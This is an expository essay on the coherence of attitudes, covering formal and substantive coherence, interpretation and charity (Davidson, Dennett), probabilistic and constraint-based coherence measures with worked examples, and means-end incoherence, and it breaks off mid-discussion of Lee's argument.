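# Coherence of Attitudes Beyond Logical Consistency, and Why Incoherent Agents Are Hard to Interpret

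## What it means for attitudes to fit together

An attitude, in the philosophical sense, is a mental state directed at something, such as a belief, a degree of belief, a desire, a preference, or an intention. Philosophers call an agent's attitudes coherent when they fit together and incoherent when they don't. Some epistemologists hold that coherence is what justifies beliefs. Decision theorists treat certain incoherent preferences as a mark of irrational choice. Some philosophers of mind argue that we can work out what another agent believes and wants only if its attitudes mostly fit together, so a badly incoherent agent would be hard, perhaps impossible, to interpret.

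An attitude is identified by its kind, such as belief or desire, and by its content. In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig gives the example of someone who believes that he will get well and also wants to get well, which are two attitudes with the same content. In *Coherence*, a survey of how philosophers use the word, Alex Worsnip describes an attitude as a stance that one can take on the basis of reasons, which excludes pains and perceptual experiences. A bather can have reasons for believing that the water is hot, but not for its feeling hot to her.

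The plainest form of incoherence is contradiction, as when someone believes both that it is raining and that it isn't. But attitudes can be incoherent without contradicting each other. Suppose a baseball fan believes that the Orioles will win today and that her evidence doesn't support this. Both beliefs could be true, since teams do win against the evidence, but something has still gone wrong in her thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes a man who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so he must get on his bike now, but doesn't intend to get on it. He has only one belief in this example, so there is no second belief to contradict it, and part of the problem is an attitude he lacks. Degrees of belief can also be incoherent. If someone is 70% confident of rain and 40% confident of no rain, the two add up to 110%,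 but the probability axioms require them to add up to 100%.

Beliefs may be logically inconsistent without being incoherent. In the preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her new book, but she also believes that at least one of them is false, because she is modest and knows from experience that books usually contain errors. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but many philosophers think she is perfectly reasonable. The case remains in dispute.

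### Two distinctions

Worsnip sorts notions of coherence by asking what counts as a clash and which mental states can take part in one.

Attitudes clash formally when their pattern alone puts them in conflict, whatever the agent's circumstances or evidence. We can see that believing *p* clashes with believing not-*p* without knowing what *p* stands for, and we can see the trouble with the man and his bike without knowing what the errand is. Formal coherence is the absence of such clashes.

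Substantive coherence depends on how well attitudes support one another, given what they are about. In Worsnip's example, the belief that a cat has muddy paws fits better with the belief that it has been outside than with the belief that it hasn't, presumably because a trip outside would explain the mud. Recognizing this requires knowledge of cats and mud, not just of a general pattern. The tension can also disappear when circumstances change. If the owner knows that the cat has been playing in a large tub of mud in the living room, she can easily believe that it stayed indoors. People who disagree about what is evidence for what will therefore also disagree about which beliefs cohere substantively. Some philosophers have tried to measure this support numerically.

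In *When Things Fail to Fit Together*, Daniel Fogal argues that attitudes can be free of clashes without fitting together. He uses the example of three siblings. Tom believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself can't. Tim believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he can fly too. Their sister Tam doesn't care about Superman, and believes that he can fly and that he loves pasta. Only Tom's beliefs clash, so a theory that equates coherence with the absence of clashes counts Tim and Tam as equally coherent, although Tim's beliefs support one another and Tam's are largely unrelated. Fogal reports that Worsnip prefers to reply that his theory was only ever about the absence of clashes. That seems fair, but it concedes that "coherent" covers both a weak property that any random set of facts can have and a stronger one that such a set can't. In the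 terms above, Tam is formally coherent, but her beliefs have almost no substantive coherence.

Worsnip's other distinction concerns experiences. Some philosophers let only attitudes into relations of coherence, while others let in perceptual experiences as well, so that a belief can fail to cohere with what its owner sees. Crossing the two distinctions gives four notions:

| | Formal | Substantive |
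|---|---|---|
| **Attitudes only** | Clash: 70% confident of rain, 40% confident of no rain | Poor fit: believing that the cat has muddy paws and that it has not been outside |
| **Experiences included** | No clear examples | Poor fit: seeming to see rain and believing that the day is dry, with no reason to distrust one's eyes |

The box is empty because having an experience as of *p* does not always clash with believing not-*p*. A spoon in a glass of water looks bent, for example, but someone who believes it is straight is not incoherent.

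If coherence is substantive and involves experiences as well as beliefs, then a belief's coherence with the rest of the mind depends partly on whether what the believer sees and hears supports it. Being coherent then starts to look like just believing what the evidence supports. Worsnip presses this point against coherentists about justification, who hold that a belief is justified by its coherence with other beliefs. If they count experiences, their view becomes hard to distinguish from that of their traditional opponents, who hold that beliefs need a foundation in something privileged, such as perception.

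### Structural and substantive rationality

The distinction between structural and substantive rationality may collapse in the same way. An agent is structurally rational when her attitudes cohere, whether or not there are good reasons for them, and substantively rational when they respond correctly to her evidence and reasons.

The Superman brothers show that responding well to evidence differs from having attitudes that fit together. Tim responds to evidence worse than Tom, because he holds two wild beliefs and Tom holds one. But Tim's attitudes are structurally better, because he has drawn the obvious conclusion and Tom hasn't. The Orioles fan illustrates the same difference. If she believes the Orioles will win while judging her own evidence inadequate, her attitudes clash. If she sincerely overrates thin evidence, her belief is just as badly supported, but her attitudes don't conflict.

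People can agree that a set of attitudes doesn't fit together without agreeing on which attitude is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will reject the first belief and an anarcho-capitalist the second, yet both can see that Ravi can't sensibly hold both. On the most common account, structural rationality is neutral about which belief he should give up. Similarly, Tom can escape his incoherence by concluding that he can fly or by giving up the belief that he is Superman, and it takes evidence to show that only one of these is a good idea.

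Not everyone accepts that there are two kinds of rationality. On one view that does without the distinction, attitudes are structurally irrational when, whatever the agent's situation, at least one of them must lack adequate support from her reasons. This works for contradictory beliefs, because no body of evidence sufficiently supports both *p* and not-*p*. The man with the bike is a harder case. Suppose that his reasons permit a trip to the supermarket without requiring one, and that his evidence shows that he can only get there by bike. Then his reasons adequately support both his intention to go and his belief that he can only get there by bike. They also permit him not to intend to get on the bike, since he was free to stay at home. Yet the combination is irrational. Defenders of the view answer that forming the intention changes what he has reason to do, but this sounds a little ad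 hoc. *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip 2021) argues for the stronger conclusion that structural rationality isn't responsiveness to reasons of any kind.

Structural verdicts are attractive because an observer can reach them without knowing anything about the agent's evidence. But she does have to know the agent's attitudes, which she can't observe directly.

### Interpretation and charity

To interpret an agent is to assign it attitudes that explain and predict what it says and does. The American philosopher Donald Davidson studied interpretation by imagining the hardest case, in which the interpreter shares no language or culture with the speaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates this case with an example that Davidson's teacher W. V. Quine made famous. A rabbit runs past, and a stranger shouts "Gavagai!" What he shouts depends on both what the word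 means in his language and what he believes is in front of him. The interpreter could infer either the meaning or the belief if she knew the other, but she knows neither.

The interpreter starts by assuming that the stranger believes what she would believe in his place, namely that there is a rabbit. This applies charity, the rule that, other things equal, the better interpretation makes the agent more rational or more often right. Davidson later divided the rule into a principle of coherence, by which the interpreter finds the speaker largely rational in thought and action, and a principle of correspondence, by which she takes his beliefs about his surroundings to be largely true. Ludwig thinks the principle of coherence is better supported. It follows from reflection on what an agent is, since attributing beliefs and desires to something explains nothing if there is no reasonable pattern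 in what it does. The principle of correspondence needs the further premise that any speaker must be interpretable, from public evidence, by any other possible speaker, and Ludwig does not think the communicative purpose of language establishes this premise.

An obvious objection is that people aren't very rational. In a well-known experiment, psychologists lay out four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and ask which cards one must turn over to check the rule that a vowel always has an odd number behind it. The right answer is E and 4, but many college students choose E and 5. Ludwig replies that the experimenters can diagnose this mistake only because they already take the students to make sense in many other ways, such as understanding the instructions, believing that the cards have two sides, and trying to answer. I think this reply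 succeeds against the claim that people are simply irrational, but it also shows that the principle of charity allows for many local errors and sets no threshold for how much coherence an agent must have. On Ludwig's own account, the less coherence one finds, the less clear it becomes that one is dealing with an agent.

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) treats interpretation as a method of prediction that can be applied to anything, which he calls the intentional stance. The interpreter assumes that the thing is a rational agent and works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have. The interpreter then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs, and checks whether it does. In Dennett's example, a woman answers the telephone and tells the caller to pick up a bottle of wine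 on the way home with his boss. Anyone who overhears her can predict that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying wine. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but he would have to calculate every swerve and stop along the road.

Dennett also claims that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. That claim is contentious, but one can use the method without accepting it. Dennett starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, with no contradictory beliefs and every implication drawn, and revises downward as the facts demand. The problem for this report is that he doesn't specify how far or in what way to revise. He says that cases of irrationality raise "particularly knotty problems of interpretation" and sets them aside.

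In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip imagines someone who knows that a friend's partner is cheating on her. He says that he firmly intends to tell her, that the only way to do so is to call her today, and that he has no intention of calling. This sounds like a joke, and listeners will not take all three statements at face value. They will decide that he merely wishes he could tell her. If he had not thought about the call all day, they would find him easier to understand. Jonathan Way (2022), in *Fitting Things Together*, a review of Worsnip's book of that name, agrees that people hesitate to attribute incoherence to others. Any account of what makes attitudes clash should address why they hesitate.

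### Three ways of being hard to interpret

"Hard to interpret" can mean several things, which call for different remedies. The division below is meant for comparing cases and is not standard in the literature. An agent may be hard to interpret in more than one of these ways.

Sometimes no assignment of attitudes fits the behaviour. Dennett says that when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive themselves, the intentional stance yields no stable account of what they believe. He compares the attempt to drawing the wiring diagram of an amplifier that has partly melted. He thinks there is then no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs the person has. A firmer realist would say that the person does have definite beliefs, which the method can't find.

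Sometimes too many assignments fit the evidence equally well, because an interpreter can change her reading of one sentence and compensate with changes elsewhere. Davidson thought this no more troubling than the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, since the rival readings describe the same underlying structure. Dennett also allows that two rival schemes may do about equally well, but he thinks radical cases are negligible in practice for human beings. People are so complicated, and have so many connections to their surroundings, that few alternatives fit. This reason applies less well to simpler systems. As he notes, a thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, and nothing inside it determines which of these its "beliefs" are about.

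An assignment of attitudes can also fit someone's behaviour but be so detailed that it predicts little. Suppose a man picks tea over coffee one day and coffee over tea the next. An interpreter can credit him with a taste for tea on Mondays and coffee on Tuesdays, then add an exception for the Tuesday when he had tea, and so on. The result fits every past choice but gives no indication of what he will drink tomorrow. Dennett's lectern is the limiting case. One could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This fits the lectern's behaviour only because we chose the attitudes to match what we already knew it would do. *grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong about applying Dennett's idea to AI systems, suggests requiring the attitudes to predict behaviour in situations unlike those already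 observed. The post adds that building a model able to pass this test would take further assumptions about how the system works inside.

These difficulties matter for coherence arguments. The premise of a coherence argument is that agents who violate certain patterns of preference or belief lose by their own standards. For example, someone with circular preferences pays a penny for each trade in an endless round. The conclusion is that agents should satisfy those patterns, or that they will come to. To apply such an argument to a particular person or machine, we need a way to tell what its attitudes are, because whether a series of trades counts as a loss by the agent's own standards depends on what the agent wanted.

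## The cat with muddy paws: measuring how well beliefs support one another

In Worsnip's example, a cat's muddy paws fit better with an outing than with a day indoors. Philosophers have proposed several formulas for how much better. One simple proposal, which Tomoji Shogenji published in 1999, compares the probability that two propositions are both true with what that probability would be if they had nothing to do with each other:

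coherence of A and B = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The ratio is 1 when the propositions are independent. It is above 1 when each makes the other more likely, and below 1 when each makes the other less likely.

Suppose the cat's owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the cat has muddy paws, a 30% chance that it has been outside, and a 9% chance of both. The ratio of the joint probability to the product of the separate probabilities is 0.09/(0.1 × 0.3), or 3, so learning that the cat had been out would triple her confidence in muddy paws. That leaves a 70% chance that the cat stayed in and a 1% chance that it stayed in and has muddy paws. The ratio for staying in and having muddy paws is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.7), or about 0.14.

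With a tub of mud in the living room, muddy paws could be just as likely indoors as out, at 10% either way. The chance that the cat went out and has muddy paws would then be 3%, and the chance that it stayed in and has muddy paws would be 7%. Both ratios would be 1, so the difference in fit would disappear, as it should.

The measure is symmetric, so the mud supports the outing exactly as much as the outing supports the mud, even though the outing explains the mud and not the other way round. If the owner is already certain that the paws are muddy, the ratio is 1 whatever else she believes, because nothing can make a certainty more probable. The measure therefore has to use the probabilities she assigned before she made up her mind.

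### Rival measures

Erik Olsson and David Glass independently proposed a different measure in 2002. It divides the probability that both propositions are true by the probability that at least one is, giving a score between 0 and 1 for how far the two overlap. Without the tub, it agrees with Shogenji's measure about the cat, scoring the outing at 0.29 and the day indoors at 0.01. With the tub, the outing scores 0.08 and the day indoors 0.10. The day indoors scores higher only because it was more probable to begin with.

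The two measures disagree more sharply about an example from *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023), in which witnesses report that Mr A and Ms B both attended a party. In one version, A is 90% likely to go, and B, who tends to avoid him, is 90% likely to go if he stays away and 60% likely if he comes. In the other, A is only 10% likely to go, and B enjoys his company, so his presence raises her chance of going from 10% to 50%.

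| | Shogenji's measure | Overlap measure |
|---|---|---|
| B avoids A, both likely to go | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| B likes A, both unlikely to go | 3.57 | 0.26 |

Hartmann and Trpin think the reports clearly fit together better when B likes A, which seems right. The overlap measure conflates how well propositions fit together with how likely they are. It also has another defect. Adding a proposition can never raise the overlap score, since it can't make it more probable that everything in the set is true, but it can improve the fit. In Hartmann and Trpin's example, "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety lives on the ground" fit together poorly until we add "Tweety is a penguin".

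Shogenji's measure has trouble with larger sets too. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, imagines a town where all and only students like to party, all and only people in their eighties watch birds, and hardly anyone is both a student and in their eighties. Suppose we have four claims about a murder suspect: he is a student, he likes to party, he is in his eighties, and he watches birds. Together the claims fit very badly. But if each group makes up a tenth of the suspects and one suspect in a thousand belongs to both, Shogenji's ratio is 0.001/0.0001, or 10, far higher than the cat's 3. The strong links between being a student and partying, and between being in one's eighties and watching birds, outweigh the conflict between the two pairs. Overlap gets this case right, with a score of about 0.005.

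Hartmann and Trpin propose a compromise that divides the actual overlap by the overlap the propositions would have if they were independent. It ranks the party correctly and gives the cat with the tub a score of 1 both ways. But on the numbers above, it gives the murder story a score of about 17, so it has this problem too.

Laurence BonJour, whose 1985 book is the standard modern defence of coherence as the source of justification, meant something richer by coherence than any of these formulas captures. He insisted that coherence is more than consistency. Trpin and Justin repeat his illustration in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*: "this chair is brown", "electrons are negatively charged" and "today is Thursday" are consistent but unrelated, while "all ravens are black", "this bird is a raven" and "this bird is black" support one another.

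The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists BonJour's criteria. A coherent system must be logically consistent, and it is less coherent the more its beliefs make one another improbable. Inferential connections between beliefs add to coherence. Unexplained anomalies reduce it, and so does a split into subsystems with few connections between them, as in the murder story. BonJour gives no rule for trading these criteria off, so when one system has more connections and another has fewer anomalies, we can't say which is more coherent. Counting connections also favours big systems, because they have more pairs of beliefs to connect, so the entry suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs.

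### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt use a different method, which gives a coherence score and also determines what to accept. Joseph, Sierra and Schorlemmer describe it in *A Coherence-Driven approach to Action Selection*. The method starts with a list of elements, such as propositions, that an agent could accept or reject. Elements that support each other get a positive constraint between them, elements that conflict get a negative one, and every constraint has a weight. The agent then divides the elements into accepted and rejected. A division satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both elements on the same side, and a negative constraint if it separates them. The most coherent division is the one whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

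The elements in the cat example are "muddy paws", "outside" and "stayed in". An outing would explain the mud, so "muddy paws" and "outside" have a positive constraint of weight 3 between them. "Muddy paws" and "stayed in" have a positive constraint of weight 1, because the cat might have dug up a houseplant. "Outside" and "stayed in" contradict each other, so they have a negative constraint of weight 5. The tub raises the weight between "muddy paws" and "stayed in" from 1 to 3. These weights are only for illustration.

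| Accepted | Rejected | Weight satisfied without the tub | With the tub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy paws, outside | Stayed in | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Muddy paws, stayed in | Outside | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| All three | None | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Outside, stayed in | Muddy paws | 0 | 0 |

The owner should conclude that the cat has been out if there is no tub, but the tub makes the two explanations tie, just as both of Shogenji's ratios became 1.

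However, swapping the accepted and rejected columns satisfies the same constraints. Accepting that the cat stayed in, and rejecting both the mud and the outing, also scores 8. The constraints alone can't break the tie, so Thagard gives observation reports some acceptability of their own. The owner can see the mud, so she accepts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this makes his theory a mild form of foundationalism, since some beliefs then have support that doesn't come from coherence.

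Constraints between pairs of claims can also miss conflicts that arise only among three. Suppose one claim is that Jane is taller than Martha, another that Martha is taller than Karen, and a third that Karen is taller than Jane. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Thagard reports that such problems can be converted into pairwise ones. The computational difficulty is harder to avoid. Three elements can be divided in eight ways and thirty in more than a billion, and no known method is both quick and certain to find the best division in every case, so programs use approximations.

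### Adding goals and intentions

The elements in this method don't have to be beliefs. Thagard and Elijah Millgram applied it to decisions, with actions and goals as elements. An action coheres with a goal it helps achieve, and actions conflict if they can't be done together. Thagard calls this deliberative coherence.

Joseph and colleagues put beliefs, desires and intentions into a single network. They were reacting to a common design for artificial agents, in which the agent picks a desire to pursue, then makes a plan, and may only then discover that the plan conflicts with something else it intends. Their agent decides on all three together, so it may drop a strong desire because a weaker one fits better with the rest.

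The example is a robot on a grid. In each cell it can either move, which earns a point, or plug itself in, which restores its energy. It starts with one lasting desire, for points, and believes that moving earns points, energy makes moving possible, and plugging in provides energy. Under one rule, if the robot desires something and believes that something else would bring it about, it comes to desire the second thing too. So the desire for points leads to a desire to move, then to a desire for energy, and then to a desire to plug in. A second rule turns desires that the robot believes it can achieve into intentions. Because it can do only one thing at a time, the intentions to move and to plug in conflict.

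When the robot is fully charged, it accepts the intention to move and rejects the intention to plug in, because that is the most coherent division. The score, which is the satisfied weight divided by the number of constraints, is about 0.65. When the robot has no energy left, it accepts every element, the score rises to about 0.98, and it plugs in. In between, it keeps moving while its need for energy is at most 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and plugs in once the need reaches 0.6.

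This behaviour is sensible, but it's weak evidence for the method, because a one-line rule to recharge when the battery is half empty would do about as well. When the energy is gone, coherence doesn't determine the action, because the robot has accepted every intention and acts on the one with the highest numerical grade.

A decision can also lead the agent to discard a belief. Joseph and colleagues accept this and compare it to cognitive dissonance, the theory that people adjust their beliefs to justify what they have done. This may be right as a description of people, but it is alarming as advice, since a robot that badly wanted points could achieve a better fit by rejecting the belief that its battery was low. Preventing this requires giving observations special weight, as Thagard does, or keeping desires from counting for or against beliefs.

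### Whether coherence is a sign of truth

BonJour held that a system of beliefs is justified if it is coherent enough, without needing a foundation. But a well-made novel is also coherent, perhaps more so than real life, as Olsson remarks. Coherence therefore needs some connection to the world before it can be a sign of truth, and the usual way to study that connection is to consider witnesses.

Suppose several witnesses who haven't conferred all report that John was at the scene of a robbery. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that their agreement can make the claim very probable even if each witness is rather unreliable, as long as each has at least a little credibility. BonJour replied that the witnesses don't need any individual credibility, because strong agreement would need explaining and the best explanation would be that they are telling the truth.

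Lewis was right, on the usual way of putting the dispute into probabilities. If John's presence starts out 10% likely, and each witness is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false, two reports raise the probability to about 31%, and five raise it to 78%. But if a single report leaves the probability unchanged, the witness is equally likely to make it whether or not John was there, and any number of such reports leaves the probability at 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers reject this way of stating independence or lack of credibility, and that BonJour later moved away from his original position.

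Even if the witnesses have some credibility, more coherent testimony is not always more likely to be true, unless we restrict which cases we compare. Two witnesses who both say "Steve did it" score higher on Shogenji's measure than two who both say "Steve, Martin or David did it", because they agree on something more specific. For the same reason, what they say is less likely to be true. Olsson objects that this test is unfair because it compares propositions in the abstract, when what matters for knowledge is whether coherence makes a difference among propositions that someone actually believes or reports.

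Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that the difficulty remains under fairer tests. Shogenji's *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?* summarises the negative results as showing that no probabilistic measure of coherence exists on which greater coherence among independent pieces of evidence always makes the hypothesis they support more probable.

This can happen, for example, with two sets of three claims. In each set, the chance that all three claims are true is 10%, and three independent witnesses each report a different claim. The sets differ in how probable the other combinations of true and false claims are. A good witness is ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a poor witness is only twice as likely.

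| | Exactly one claim false | Exactly two false | All three false | Chance that all are true after good witnesses report them | After poor witnesses report them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 20% | 10% | 60% | 82% | 33% |
| Second set | 10% | 60% | 20% | 86% | 31% |

With good witnesses, the main danger is a single false report, which is more likely in the first set. With poor witnesses, two false reports become a serious possibility, and that counts more against the second set. A coherence measure depends only on the probabilities of the claims, which are the same whoever reports them. So if it ranks either set above the other, it will be wrong for one kind of witness. A measure that also took the witnesses' reliability into account would no longer measure only how well the claims fit together.

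Coherence may still be a rough guide to truth. Hartmann and Trpin generated random sets of two to seven propositions, required that a true piece of evidence support each proposition, and tested how well the overlap measures and their own compromise identified the sets whose propositions were all true. All of them did better than chance. But the test assumed that the evidence was true, which a person deciding whether to believe a surprising report can't take for granted.

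### Treating a drop in coherence as a warning

Trpin and Justin drop that assumption and look at agents who use coherence to decide which evidence to trust. They begin with two episodes from physics. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Many physicists suspected a mistake because the result clashed so badly with relativity, and the cause turned out to be a faulty cable connection. The same attitude did harm after Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron in 1913. His answer was slightly off because he had used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, and for decades physicists played down better measurements that disagreed with it.

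The simulated world has four events: it is cloudy, the sprinkler is on, it rains, and the grass is wet. The agents know which events depend on which, but not how strongly, and their initial estimates may be close to the truth or far from it. In each of 50 rounds they observe 100 states of the world. An ordinary agent updates on everything it sees. A coherence agent first works out which state of the world it would consider most probable after updating, such as clouds, rain, no sprinkler and wet grass. If that state is less coherent than the one it considered most probable before, the agent discards all of that round's observations. Trpin and Justin tried Shogenji's measure, the overlap measure and the compromise, and found that the choice made little difference.

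They corrupted the evidence in two ways. In the noisy runs, they randomly flipped between 5% and 30% of the observed values. In the biased runs, some observations came from a doctored version of the world, such as one in which a sprinkler factory had played down the role of rain. The doctored world's most probable state was less coherent than the real one's, so the coherence agents had a fair chance of detecting the bias.

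At the end, Trpin and Justin measured how far each agent's probabilities were from the true ones, using a standard distance measure on which zero is a perfect match. With 30% noise and good initial estimates, the coherence agents ended up 0.59 closer to the truth than ordinary agents. With the same noise and poor initial estimates, their advantage shrank to 0.12. With 5% noise, the coherence agents gained almost nothing when their initial estimates were good and did worse than ordinary agents when they were poor. In the biased runs they did worse in almost every condition, by up to 0.14, and some moved away from the truth while ordinary agents in the same conditions moved towards it. A larger world with eight events produced the same pattern with bigger differences.

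Trpin and Justin attribute the benefit under noise to conservatism. Coherence agents change their minds less, which helps if they started out nearly right and most new evidence is bad. But an agent that ignored all the evidence would have the same advantage, and one that threw out batches at random might too. The study compares coherence agents only with agents who accept everything, so it doesn't show that coherence identifies bad evidence. The biased runs, where the agents needed to tell good observations from bad ones, suggest that it often doesn't.

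### What the measures need as input

Trpin and Justin could calculate how coherent their agents were because they had programmed the agents' beliefs. Shogenji's measure and constraint satisfaction also require someone to identify the attitudes first. Shogenji's measure needs a list of propositions and their probabilities, and constraint satisfaction needs a list of elements and a weight for each connection.

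An interpreter starts without such a list. Suppose a visitor hears the cat's owner say that its paws are muddy and that it has been indoors all day. If the owner's probabilities are those of the ordinary case, her two beliefs score 0.14. If she knows about a tub of mud in the next room, they score 1 or close to it. The owner says the same thing in both cases. The visitor could charitably assume there is such a tub, but then the higher score reflects a belief that the visitor supplied.

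## Intending an end but not the means: when attitudes clash

Nora intends to catch the nine o'clock train. She believes that catching it requires leaving the house by half past eight, but she doesn't intend to leave by then. Her beliefs don't contradict each other, but her attitudes still clash. Philosophers call this combination of attitudes means-end incoherence.

The case needs more detail, because as described Nora may have done nothing wrong. She may believe that her sister will make her leave at 8:20 whatever she intends, in which case she can sensibly leave the matter to her sister. For this reason, Fink suggests in *What (in)coherence is not* that the belief should be that the end requires *intending* the means, not just that the means must come about. Nora can also put off deciding when to leave at 7:00 and still catch the train, so Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as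 Joint Satisfiability*, require a belief that one must intend the means now. In the revised case, it is 8:25 and nobody will make Nora leave. She believes that she will miss the train unless she now intends to leave by 8:30, but she still has no such intention.

If she only wanted to catch the train, there would be no puzzle, since people often want things without acting on them. The puzzle must come from something that intending adds to wanting.

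### What intentions are for

Michael Bratman gave an influential account of the difference in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. People have little time to deliberate when they act, and they need to coordinate their actions with their own later actions and with other people's. Intentions let them settle some questions in advance. Once Nora intends to catch the nine o'clock train, she stops weighing the trip against a day at home unless something new comes up. She treats the trip as settled when she makes other plans, so she packs a bag and turns down lunch with a neighbour. Her aunt also relies on Nora's intention and sets off to meet her train.

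Plans of this sort usually start out incomplete. When Nora decided yesterday to take the train, she didn't have to decide when to leave the house. But she has to fill in such details in time, or the plan will fail and her aunt will wait on the platform for nothing. So, on Bratman's view, someone who intends an end must also form intentions to take the necessary means. Plans must also be consistent with one another and with the planner's beliefs. Suppose Nora intends to catch the train and to let a plumber in at nine, but believes she can't do both. If she is right, at least one plan will fail, so her aunt and the plumber can't both rely on her. She could want to do both without being at fault, because desires don't settle what she will do.

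This explains why creatures like us do well to keep our plans coherent, but it may not explain what is wrong with Nora in particular. If the train is running late, or her aunt has forgotten about the visit, Nora's lapse harms nobody, yet she seems just as muddled. An interpreter also can't work out from the usefulness of coherent plans how muddled Nora can be before we should stop saying that she intends to catch the train.

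### Attitudes that don't survive being seen together

Worsnip answers that question with an account of what incoherence is. On this account, attitudes are jointly incoherent if and only if it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them all is disposed, under full transparency, to give up at least one. Lacking an attitude counts as an attitude here, so Nora can give up her lack of an intention to leave by forming the intention. Full transparency means that she knows and consciously believes that she has all the attitudes in question, without deceiving herself or keeping one part of her mind apart from another, but she doesn't have to notice that they break any rule.

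The words "part of what they are" exclude clashes that arise only from a person's quirks. Fink gives the example of someone who is scared of becoming obese and will drop either her intention to eat sugar or her intention to eat butter when she notices that she has both. Her fear causes this reaction. Intending to eat butter doesn't by itself involve any readiness to give up sugar, so the two intentions are not incoherent.

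On this account, people are often incoherent. Nora may know when she has to leave but spend the morning answering emails, because she dreads the visit and would rather not think about the time. Her attitudes clash even while she is typing, because she would revise one of them if she considered them all together.

Suppose Nora's flatmate points at the clock and Nora calmly reports all three attitudes, like the man who firmly intended to tell his friend about her cheating partner but not to call her. Worsnip thinks that either Nora's mind must be less transparent to her than it seems, or we must have described it wrongly. Perhaps she only wishes she could make the train, or isn't really convinced about half past eight. Any theory of mind needs a way to tell intentions from wishes. He proposes that an intention, unlike a wish, can't persist when someone clearly sees that she isn't taking the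 means.

If the flatmate reminds Nora of the time and she grabs her bag, an interpreter has some evidence that she intended to catch the train all along, though she might have decided on the spot. If she shrugs and goes back to her emails, the interpreter was probably wrong to describe her as intending to catch it.

The interpreter also has to assume less than people often think Davidson's principle of charity requires. In an example from Worsnip, a man who intends to drink a beer heads for the fridge, and we conclude that he believes there is beer in it. In doing so, we assume that his attitudes fit together. Otherwise we would have no reason to favour that belief over the belief that the only beer is in the garage. We don't have to assume that he should be drinking beer, or that he has good evidence about what is in the fridge. We can still understand what he is doing if he is missing a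 child support hearing and relying on a vague memory.

One might object that this gives too little weight to people's reports about themselves. Nora could insist that she is fully aware of having all three attitudes, and even hold a philosophical theory on which nothing is wrong with them. Worsnip replies that any substantive theory of intention or belief will imply that some people misclassify their own states, so a sincere report can't settle which attitudes someone has. That is a fair reply, but it also protects his account from apparent counterexamples, since anyone who seems to keep all three attitudes calmly will be judged not to have had them all. He accepts that his claims are about how to interpret observations and rule out no particular observation.

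Other evidence about Nora can make the reclassification more or less believable. If she has bought a non-refundable ticket, packed, and told her aunt when to expect her, saying that she only wishes she could go explains little of what she has done. If she then sits there at 8:25 with everything in view, neither description fits all of her behaviour. She is hard to interpret in the first of the ways distinguished earlier, because no assignment of attitudes fits.

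Some clashes are milder. Someone may think clearly that she ought to leave now and realize that she isn't going to, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. Most of us find that easy to understand. To accommodate this, Worsnip says incoherence comes in degrees, depending on how strongly people are disposed to revise their attitudes. In akrasia, the disposition is weak enough that something can sometimes block it. He thinks it is stronger in cases like Nora's, and he is inclined to say that nobody can hold all three of her attitudes for long while fully aware of them.

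In his 2021 book, *Fitting Things Together*, Worsnip offers the same condition only as a test that all and only incoherent sets of attitudes pass. Fogal notes that the book is officially neutral on whether incoherence consists in passing it. This weaker claim helps Worsnip with an objection from Fullhart and Martinez. When Nora looks at the clock and changes her mind, she sees that she must give up one of her attitudes and reasons about which, rather than merely making an association, as when snow reminds someone of Christmas. But if she revises *because* she sees that her attitudes clash, her tendency to revise can't explain the clash. A test avoids this problem because it can detect incoherence without explaining it.

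### Could anyone really be in this state?

Lee (2020) goes further in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, arguing that a rule against Nora's attitudes applies only under conditions in which nobody can have them.

The argument begins with another such speech, in which a man says that he intends to visit a friend, that he must get a cab now to do so, and that he doesn't intend to get one, but denies that he has given up on the visit. Lee finds this unintelligible, which is different from finding it bad. We may think it monstrous to intend to torture someone, but we understand what it is to have that intention and can predict what a person who has it will do. In the cab case, we can't tell what state of mind the man is describing.

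Lee's explanation is that attitudes can't clash in this way while they are all active. An attitude is active when a person is using it in thought or action, as Nora uses her belief about half past eight when she works out whether she has time for coffee. Using an attitude is different from being conscious of it. People can reason from a belief without noticing that they have it, and a patient can learn in therapy that she has a belief she never uses.

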